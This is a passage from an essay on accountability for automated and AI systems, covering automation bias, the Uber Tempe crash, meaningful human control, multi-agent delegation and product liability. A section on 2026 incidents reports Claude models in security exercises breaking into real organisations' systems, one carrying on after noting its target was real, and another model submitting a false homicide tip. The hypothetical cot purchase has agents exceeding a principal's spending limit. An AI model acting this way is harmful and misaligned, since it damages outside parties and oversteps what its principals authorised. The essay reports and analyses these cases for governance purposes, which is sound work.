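Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, often with simulated aircraft. It leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and commission errors, in which someone follows the machine's advice despite better evidence against it.

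Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They had to keep the aircraft on target, watch four gauges and press a button at certain points on a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

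The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students who flew without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they thought its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They also did better overall than the students without it, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events instead of 84. The aid therefore reduced total errors but made students worse at catching the errors it made. An organisation that looks only at the total could conclude that its human supervisors are doing well.

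The participants were students earning course credit, and no lives depended on their decisions. But Green cites similar findings from real workplaces. London police supervising a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial match that was clearly wrong.

Other professionals override software too often. Judges in several parts of the United States often reject its recommendations to release defendants before trial, which keeps more people in jail. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Giving judges in these courts more freedom to override the software would not help, because they already do so often, usually with worse results.

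Some of the evidence is positive. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the software's errors. Whether reviewers can see facts that the software lacks may matter. Explanations help less than one might expect. Several studies found that an explanation can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and another found that showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors.

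CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces such failures to the technology's design and the organisation as well as the user.

Green concludes from this evidence that people cannot reliably provide the protection that oversight policies are meant to ensure, and that the policies therefore make flawed software look safe while moving responsibility from the leaders who adopted it to the staff who operate it. He illustrates the first conclusion with a Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a software-generated risk score as long as they kept their own discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless if it doesn't affect sentences, and needs a better safeguard than a judge's discretion if it does.

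Green would keep the human reviewer but require an agency to justify in writing why it needs the software, provide evidence that people can supervise it effectively, and win public approval before using it. This seems sensible, though the evidence supports a narrower claim than his. It shows that organisations should not assume oversight works. The example of the staff in Allegheny County suggests that it sometimes does, and an agency can find out by testing its own reviewers.

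### Does answering for the result make people more careful?

If supervisors defer to machines because they face no consequences for doing so, holding them accountable for the result should help. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this remedy on two groups of people. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins's thesis on how people work with automation cites that experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance.

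Professional pilots gave a different result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would have to account for what they did. Being told this made no significant difference to their performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

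The two results may be compatible, since a pilot already answers for the lives of everyone on board and an experimenter can add little to that accountability. But the second finding about pilots is only a correlation. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might not lead to more checking.

Accountability can even make people less critical. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) summarises a field study of several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which its researchers described in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. Companies expected employees to justify and defend decisions that AI had made. When employees could not keep learning from the people they explained these decisions to, having to explain them tended to push employees to accept the AI's answer. The effect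 of accountability therefore depends on what people must answer for. Caseworkers who must answer for the accuracy of refusals have a reason to look for mistakes, but having to defend every refusal to claimants gives them a reason not to find any.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people may hold a human operator responsible even though the operator had little control over how it behaved. It compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the people inside do not take the full force. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in business, points out that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. It may do so by accident or by design.

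Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents. Her cases include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, according to Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a reprinted newspaper column. The column places the driver of an Uber test car in the same position.

The concept combines the claim that blame tends to fall on the nearest person with the claim that this person does not deserve it. Researchers can check the first claim by looking at prosecutions, press coverage and experiments, while the second depends on how much the person could control. The Uber case supports the first claim much better than the second.

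### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds:

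- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The sensors detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object by turns, and ignored her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.
- **1.2 seconds:** The software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.
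- **About 1 second:** Vasquez looked up.
- **0.2 seconds:** The wait ended. The software could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed it to brake as hard as it could merely to soften one.
- **0.02 seconds:** Vasquez began to steer.

A television show had been streaming on Vasquez's phone for the whole trip, and she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers said she had instead been looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

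The investigators also examined Uber's decisions in the months before the crash. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road at times to record events on a tablet. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

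| Decision or failure | Whose it was | What the NTSB concluded | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a phone instead of the road | Vasquez | Probable cause of the crash | Guilty plea, three years' probation |
| Rarely checking the cabin videos | Uber | Contributed to the crash | No charge |
| Using one operator instead of two | Uber | Removed a safeguard and made the job harder | No charge |
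| Switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it | Uber | Increased the risk of testing on public roads | No charge |

The contributing factors listed by the NTSB also included Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, so its finding about the probable cause was not a judgment about who deserved punishment. US law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

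Eight months before that report appeared, Polk (2019), a county attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that did not explain why. The local prosecutor's office had passed the case to Polk's county because it had once worked with Uber. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

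At the hearing, her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber left her without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

Vasquez does not fit Elish's description of someone with little control. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and she would have had enough time to react if she had been watching. Uber had taught her about the system's limitations and trained her to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

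The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and notes that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails. A more reliable self-driving car is therefore harder to supervise. This explains why an operator's attention drifts after many uneventful trips, and it is a strong reason to blame a company that relied on the operator's attention alone. It is a weaker excuse for streaming a television show, which Vasquez knew was against the rules.

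So she deserved some blame, but prosecutors charged nobody else. The concept would fit much better if she had looked down for three seconds to record an event on the tablet, as Uber required, and had hit Herzberg in the same way. An investigator would still have found that she wasn't watching the road, but blaming her would have been unfair, because Uber had given her two tasks that she could not do at once.

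### Whom observers blame

One prosecution cannot show whether people generally blame the human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies in which participants judged invented crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each car, a main driver steered and a second driver could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. For machine drivers, the researchers combined the ratings of the car and its manufacturer.

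In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake, and it made no significant difference whether that driver was a person or a machine.

The result changed when both drivers failed, as they did in Tempe. The main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian, and the second driver did not step in. Participants now blamed the machine less than the person, whichever of them was supervising. These are the average ratings for the car and its maker in the second study:

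| Who had control | Blame for the car and its maker |
|---|---|
| Machine driving alone | 75.6 |
| Machine driving, person supervising | 59.5 |
| Person driving, machine supervising | 48.5 |

A machine that drove into a pedestrian therefore received about 16 points less blame when a person was supposed to be watching it, although it behaved the same way in both cases. Participants had rated people and machines as equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine does not explain the difference. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers and suggest that national safety rules may be necessary.

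They compare this with the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, when neither the car nor its driver braked for a lorry. Rumours soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence that he had been.

Other results do not fit the crumple-zone claim. The effect disappeared in the third study, where drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Awad and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people sometimes blamed robots more than humans for the same decision. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that participants tended to blame the machine driver more in every type of accident. This is weak evidence, though, because the paper also states that the "man-in-the-loop" receives more blame than the machine.

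The experiments therefore support a limited version of the claim, that a human supervisor who also made a mistake can draw blame away from the machine and its maker. They do not show that people generally excuse machines. The participants read short invented stories, and a real jury may judge differently after hearing days of evidence about the company.

### Explaining a decision that someone else's software made

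The supervisors in these studies could have stopped the car, but some workers have to answer for decisions they can neither stop nor explain. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used AI at work for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five worked in or under management systems such as software that allocates shifts. Each interview took place at the person's workplace and lasted about an hour and a half.

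The doctors made the final decisions and answered for them, whereas the bank employees had to tell customers whether the software had approved or refused their loans. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one of them said. A loan officer recalled two friends with very similar applications. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the customer that he didn't know why and that he was sorry. Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but the system gave the managers few ways to record this or change the result.

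Lee and colleagues call such an employee the "explainer-of-record". They describe the mismatch as an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker still has to answer for an outcome after the power to decide it has moved to the software. The employees asked for explanations they could pass on, such as what a customer would need to change to get a loan. Such explanations would help employees deal with customers, but would not by themselves let an employee correct an unfair refusal.

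The study shows how this position feels more clearly than how common it is. It included only the five bank employees, and the researchers chose their cases for contrast, so staff at other banks might have more power. The interviews also concern awkward conversations with customers, which are much less serious than a prosecution, so Vasquez is the better example of serious blame. But the loan officer had less control over his decisions than she had over her car, which makes him the better example of limited control.

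### Two conditions for fair blame

Deciding when a supervisor deserves blame requires some standard of how much control is enough. The best-known candidate is meaningful human control. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it soon became central to UN talks on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned it into two conditions:

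1. **Tracking:** The system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
2. **Tracing:** It is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

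The tracing condition is similar to the tracing principle, which follows responsibility back to an earlier choice, but the condition applies in advance, as a requirement for designing a system.

Both conditions describe a whole system, so they need adapting to apply to one supervisor. Blaming a supervisor seems fair if the system would have responded to what they did, and if they understood both its weaknesses and their own role. The bank employees do not meet the first condition, because the software ignored whatever they knew about the customer. The caseworker does not meet the second, because they had no way of knowing that the software had misread the holiday pay. The reviewers of the Minab target list may not meet it either, if nobody gave them the newer intelligence.

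Vasquez meets both parts reasonably well. The car would have responded if she had braked, and she knew she was there because the system could fail. Nothing indicates that she knew about the one-second wait before braking, but she didn't need to know this to understand that she had to watch the road.

The same conditions point to Uber. Everyone involved had an overriding reason not to hit pedestrians, and the software could not respond to that reason when someone crossed outside a crosswalk. Only an attentive operator could make up for this, but Uber had removed the second operator and rarely checked on the first. Its managers knew about the missing safeguards and had the power to restore them. The outcome can therefore be traced to them as well as to Vasquez, and blaming her is fair only if it does not excuse them.

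### Passing the test on paper

Critics say that meaningful human control is too vague to use. Liu and Xu report that it has no generally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Green found that none of the policies demanding "meaningful" oversight defined it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) accepts the two conditions as a starting point but argues that the account contains an ambiguity, which he tries to resolve so that designers can apply the account.

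The Tempe car shows one reason why the tracking condition is hard to apply. Uber's engineers wanted to keep the car from braking suddenly for false alarms, because sudden stops could be dangerous. A system that waits a second before braking responds to that reason but not to a pedestrian's interest in staying alive. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven require the system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons, but someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant and what to do when they conflict.

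The tracing condition can instead be too easy to meet. It requires at least one person, and a company can supply one by training an operator, explaining the system's limits and getting a signature. Green makes a similar objection to laws against "solely" automated decisions. Any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of these laws, so an agency can comply by paying someone to click "accept".

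After the crash, Uber required operators to acknowledge its phone policy individually, where previously it had been part of a larger booklet. This may have made some operators more careful, but it would also have made it easier to blame the operator in any later crash. Other changes made the operator's task more manageable. Uber put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also rewrote its own software. In a simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

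A forum can distinguish the two kinds of measure by asking for evidence that supervisors catch mistakes. The benefits office could mix twenty files it knows are wrong into an ordinary week's work and count how many its caseworkers reject. If they rejected only two, the office would know that a four-minute review catches few mistakes, and it could no longer reasonably blame a caseworker for missing one.

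## AI agents that act on someone's behalf

When an AI agent operates software or instructs another agent, often nobody looks at the action before it takes effect, whereas a caseworker at least sees a file before the office refuses a claim. The person or organisation an agent acts for, called its principal, delegates by giving it a task and some limits, such as what it may spend or which accounts it may use. The agent may then pass parts of the task to other agents, which may belong to other companies and may receive only a reworded version of the instruction.

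### One purchase, three agents

In a hypothetical case, Ms Brandt, who runs a nursery school, types an instruction to the assistant in her office software: "Buy twelve cots for the baby room. Spend no more than £1,500, and get them here by 1 September."

The assistant writes to a purchasing agent at an online buying service: "Source 12 cots, budget £1,500, delivery by 1 September." The purchasing agent finds no one who can sell twelve cots at that price in time, but one supplier rents them out for £125 a month, with a minimum term of two years. A year's rent is £1,500, so the purchasing agent treats the budget as annual and tells a payment company's checkout agent to accept the offer. The checkout agent accepts the terms and pays the first £125. The cots arrive on time, but the nursery is committed to paying £3,000 in total to rent them for two years.

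| Step | How the instruction changed | Problem with authority | Who had approved what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Brandt to assistant | It did not | The assistant could use the nursery's whole account | Ms Brandt approved a purchase of up to £1,500 |
| Assistant to purchasing agent | "Buy" became "source", and a ceiling became a budget | The assistant passed on its access without narrowing it | Ms Brandt had linked the buying service in January |
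| Purchasing agent to checkout agent | A total became a yearly sum | The rental cost twice her limit | The bookkeeper had allowed rentals in March, to lease a photocopier |
| Checkout agent to supplier | A two-year contract became a payment of £125 | The agent checked the payment but not the commitment | A manager at the payment company had decided that only payments above £500 need a person's confirmation |

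Each step relied on someone's approval, but nobody approved a two-year rental. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn that individually authorised steps can add up in this way to an outcome no one considered. They call every handover between agents a potential accountability gap.

Wording also gets lost when one agent hands a task to another. *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (Hron, 2026) reports a discussion among AI companies in which an OpenAI engineer described agents that share lasting working notes, so that source material stays intact throughout a task. Hron has a commercial interest in the subject, as an executive at Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to professionals. Still, shared notes would have helped here, because the checkout agent would have had Ms Brandt's own sentence, including "buy" and "no more than". It might have misread the sentence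 too, but an investigator could at least have compared the sentence with the contract.

The companies' contracts may not take any of this into account. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that the terms of service it examined treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, however much the agent did on its own. Under such terms, Ms Brandt is in the same position as if she had signed the rental contract herself. The paper suggests recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan and who carried it out. Such a record would show that Ms Brandt started a purchase and that nobody approved the plan.

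### Three ways to keep the chain traceable

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier tells the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It is like a watermark on a generated image, but also covers what the agent does through other software. Monitoring examines the agent's actions as they happen, while a log records them for later. Each measure can be more or less intrusive, and the paper discusses the risks that the data could pose to privacy and that it could concentrate power in a few hands.

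*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents are in some ways easier to track than human employees, because developers can build them to record everything they do. But they also work at a speed and scale that ordinary monitoring cannot match.

Engineers want to adapt everyday login standards to establish that an agent had permission, which identifiers and logs do not show. The best known standard, OAuth 2.0, lets a person give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing a password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person present to consent and a single handover of access, from one program to one service. Ms Brandt's order involved several handovers, and she was present only for the first. Without changes to the standard, an agent either reuses its user's credentials, so the supplier cannot tell the agent from the user, or holds a permanent key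 that gives far more access than the task requires.

In the scheme that South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose, the user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and issues it a delegation token, a digital credential that others can verify. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, which gives an auditor a link between them from the first step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, extends the idea to longer chains. Systems must check the whole chain, and no agent may pass on more than it was given:

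checkout agent's permissions ⊆ purchasing agent's ⊆ assistant's ⊆ Ms Brandt's

(The sign ⊆ means "is contained in".) The proposal also requires explicit consent to each delegation and a way to revoke it, and recommends an expiry date.

How much this would have helped Ms Brandt depends on the kind of limit her token set. If it had capped the nursery's total commitment at £1,500, a checkout agent that compared the contract with the token would have had to refuse. The £125 payment would have gone through, with a valid signature at every step, if the £1,500 cap applied only to each payment. Revoking the token afterwards would stop the agents from acting further in her name, but the supplier would still have its contract.

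The third proposal is to put a named person in charge of each agent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that current governance instruments do not let anyone delegate accountability to a machine.

| Measure | What it could show about the cots | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | That software, and not Ms Brandt, accepted the contract | Who had instructed the software |
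| Activity log | When "no more than" became "budget" | Whether anyone had permitted the change |
| Delegation token | Whose permission each agent held, and its limits | Whether those limits matched what Ms Brandt meant |
| Named owner | Whom she should call | Whether that person could have prevented the rental |

None of these measures divides responsibility among the parties. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) states that provenance can indicate how much each party contributed, but that assigning responsibility takes a further step. The paper proposes to compute each party's share of responsibility. In its example, the end user bears almost none unless they had authorised the risk or been warned of it, which is nearly the opposite of the terms of service. But the calculation needs weights for the different dimensions of responsibility, and most of the dispute is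 over how to choose them. The result depends on those weights, much as Audita's verdicts depended on its register of duties.

### Standards and adoption in 2026

Agents could pass work to one another before anyone had agreed how to record it. Under Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, released in April 2025, each agent publishes a "card" listing its abilities and login requirements, which other agents read when deciding whether to give it a task. A year later, Kurtz and Krawiecka wrote that delegations made this way still lacked accountability structures that outsiders could verify cryptographically.

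There is no common format for the chain itself. According to *AI Identity*, a NIST project and industry guidelines both list this as an obstacle to adoption by businesses. NIST started the project, which covers identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, in 2026. Singapore released a governance framework for agents in January, and in February the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a framework under which agents earn more autonomy in four stages. Software Architecture Gathering's conference announcement, *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), defines meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, the capacity to intervene, and traceability.

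Evidence on what organisations do is thinner. Kurtz and Krawiecka assert that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. They also report that machine identities outnumber human ones in businesses by more than 80 to 1, but that figure includes automated workflows and ordinary service accounts, so it is weak evidence of how many AI agents are in use or how many have an owner. The law was also unsettled in December, when Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) found that gaps in liability remained, especially for model developers.

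### Claude models on real systems

Two incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 had much shorter chains than Ms Brandt's order. Anthropic itself was the principal, and each run involved a single model.

In security exercises, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic reported in September that in four incidents, models broke into real organisations' systems instead. One attacked a company that happened to share the fictional target's name. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real company, but carried on. An internal research model stopped, though it kept going in most of Anthropic's reruns.

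People had made the relevant decisions earlier. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the exercises, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the exercises connected to the internet. The models' instructions stated that there was no connection and did not specify which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic accepts in its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), that checking the connections carefully beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to expose the problem sooner.

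OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test prompted Anthropic to start searching the records of 141,006 runs two days later. Anthropic found three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it had reached by the time of the report had noticed nothing. The search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light in August while staff were collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group. A complete record of that break-in had existed for about seven months before anyone read it for this purpose, so better logging would not have exposed it sooner.

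Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about themselves. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, changing the evidence that the systems were real. Strengthening that evidence had little effect on what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

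Responsibility still lies with people, but this moves attention from those who set up the exercise to those who trained the model and tested it before release, since Anthropic concedes that its tests had not revealed a problem this severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that supports this wider reading. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration does not explain those actions.

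Anthropic said in July that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and it has since tightened monitoring and its requirements for partners. METR may read the records and question employees, who may share confidential information with it. That covers two of the three elements in Bovens's definition of accountability. But METR works under an agreement with the company it is investigating, and it cannot impose a penalty.

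### A false tip in Philadelphia

The second incident did less damage but is in some ways more troubling. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned on 18 July to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing.

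The model did roughly what the task required. People had decided that it should both propose the tasks and perform them on live pages that nobody had selected. Anderson mentions another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. That model seems to have crossed a limit people had set, whereas in the Philadelphia case the more obvious fault is in the task.

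Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

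If the form had carried an agent identifier showing that an Anthropic model had sent it, the police could have called the company that afternoon. But an identifier helps only if the agent carries it and the website can read it, and a small police site is unlikely to be among the first to adopt the system.

### Does responsibility drain away?

A conceptual framework published in *Digital Society* in 2026 describes a "responsibility cascade", in which, according to SmarterArticles' summary, moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of an agentic workflow. The cots show why the idea is appealing, because each approval had less to do with the outcome than the one before. Ms Brandt knew what she wanted but never saw the rental, the bookkeeper was thinking about a photocopier, and the manager at the payment company had never heard of the nursery.

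"Draining away" is still a doubtful description, because it suggests that some of a fixed amount of responsibility has gone. The responsibility is scattered among three people, as in other cases of many hands. An investigator could identify and date their decisions, and at least one looks careless, because confirming payments by size, regardless of contract, invites this mistake. The two Anthropic incidents also count against treating the number of steps as the main difficulty, since one agent and one principal were enough to produce months of silence. A conceptual framework cannot show how often responsibility becomes harder to assign as chains grow longer; that would require comparing incidents with short and long chains.

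### An owner on paper

SmarterArticles reports that in September *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group surveyed 29 experts, 72 per cent of whom agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The article presenting the results recommends naming a person accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that uses it. SmarterArticles objects that naming a person is much easier than building a system of shared responsibility, so the employee who signed may end up in the moral crumple zone. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) found the same pattern in software projects' documentation on who is responsible for agents' work.

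*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when agents produce changes faster than people can examine them, people keep approving the changes as a formality but understand less of what they approve. It also argues that adding automated checks widens the gap between approval and understanding.

Ghanem's work on software security suggests one reason to distrust such checks, which is that they may fail on the same cases as the agent being checked. Suppose a buying service has a second agent review the first one's orders. One order in ten is unusual. On those, the first agent errs half the time and the reviewer misses half of the errors, while neither makes mistakes on ordinary orders. Averaged over all orders, both failure rates are 5 per cent. If the owner assumed that the agents fail independently, they would multiply the two rates and expect 0.25 per cent of orders to go wrong unnoticed.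 The real figure is ten times higher, at 2.5 per cent, because both agents fail only on the unusual orders. Ghanem expects this overlap to grow when both agents are built on the same or similar models, though he presents his broader claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The objection is convincing against owners who approve actions one at a time. *The Responsibility Vacuum* also allows for a person to answer for a batch of decisions or for the system as a whole. Such an owner at the buying service would not have to read the nursery's order, but would have to know that the purchasing agent may turn a purchase into a rental, be able to switch that off, and have time to look at a sample of contracts each week. If the service gave the owner only the title, the person Ms Brandt reached by phone could apologise for the cots but would have had no more control over the rental than she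 did.

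## Legal liability when fault is hard to locate

A court can order a company to pay for a harm without finding that anyone there deserves blame. This can help people like the family of the emergency patient who died after the software company and the hospital had each corrected the same fault in her urgency score. The family can sue both organisations even though no one is obviously to blame.

### Four rules, one death

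**Negligence** law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The engineer and the analyst both tested their changes, so a claim that either was careless would probably fail. The family would do better to argue that the hospital was careless in having no procedure for coordinating changes. The family would then need evidence of what careful hospitals do, which may be scarce while the technology is new. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo describes a similar difficulty for people who sue AI makers in the United States. They must show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the norms of reasonable practice are still forming. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

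**Strict liability** makes defendants liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. Courts and legislators traditionally reserve it for unusual dangers such as blasting or keeping wild animals. Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the EU never adopted it.

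**An employer's liability** covers wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It helps victims when a careless employee could never afford the compensation. It may not help in this case, because if the analyst did nothing wrong, there is no wrong of hers for the hospital to answer for. A principal is similarly liable for what an authorised agent does. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit expect courts to ask whether the deployer of an AI agent authorised its conduct. Software makers can also face claims based on agency. A US court let discrimination claims against Workday, a maker of recruitment software, proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it.

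**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Its modern form depends on the product's safety rather than the manufacturer's conduct, although American claims often combine it with negligence. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* also predicts claims that developers failed to warn customers about an agent's limitations. The family could likewise argue that the software company should have told the hospital about its correction.

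| Rule | What the family must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed the woman a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused her death | Each change looks careful on its own |
| Strict liability | The law treats the activity as specially dangerous, and it caused her death | Software that ranks patients is probably not in that class |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong at work that caused her death | Perhaps no employee did |
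| Product liability | The software was defective, and the defect caused her death | The evidence is on the company's computers |

Under every rule, the family must also address the possibility that the woman would have died even if a doctor had seen her immediately. But the court never has to decide whether the analyst is a bad person or deserves resentment.

### Software as a product

The EU has made the fourth rule much easier to use against software companies. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law for products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law. (The original text covered products "after 9 December", which left those launched that day under neither law. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December.) Member states must write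 the Directive into their own laws, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), on an Austrian business blog, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The Directive counts software as a product. Its recitals (explanatory notes before the articles), in a text from the Council of the European Union, add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity.

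Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination when they occur alone. The Directive would therefore give Mr Odell nothing for his lost housing support, and Ms Brandt's nursery nothing for its two-year rental of cots. Many of the harms that AI systems cause in offices are similarly excluded.

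A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. If Matthias's learning lift had injured the executive instead of making him late, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by arguing that the lift had learned the behaviour itself.

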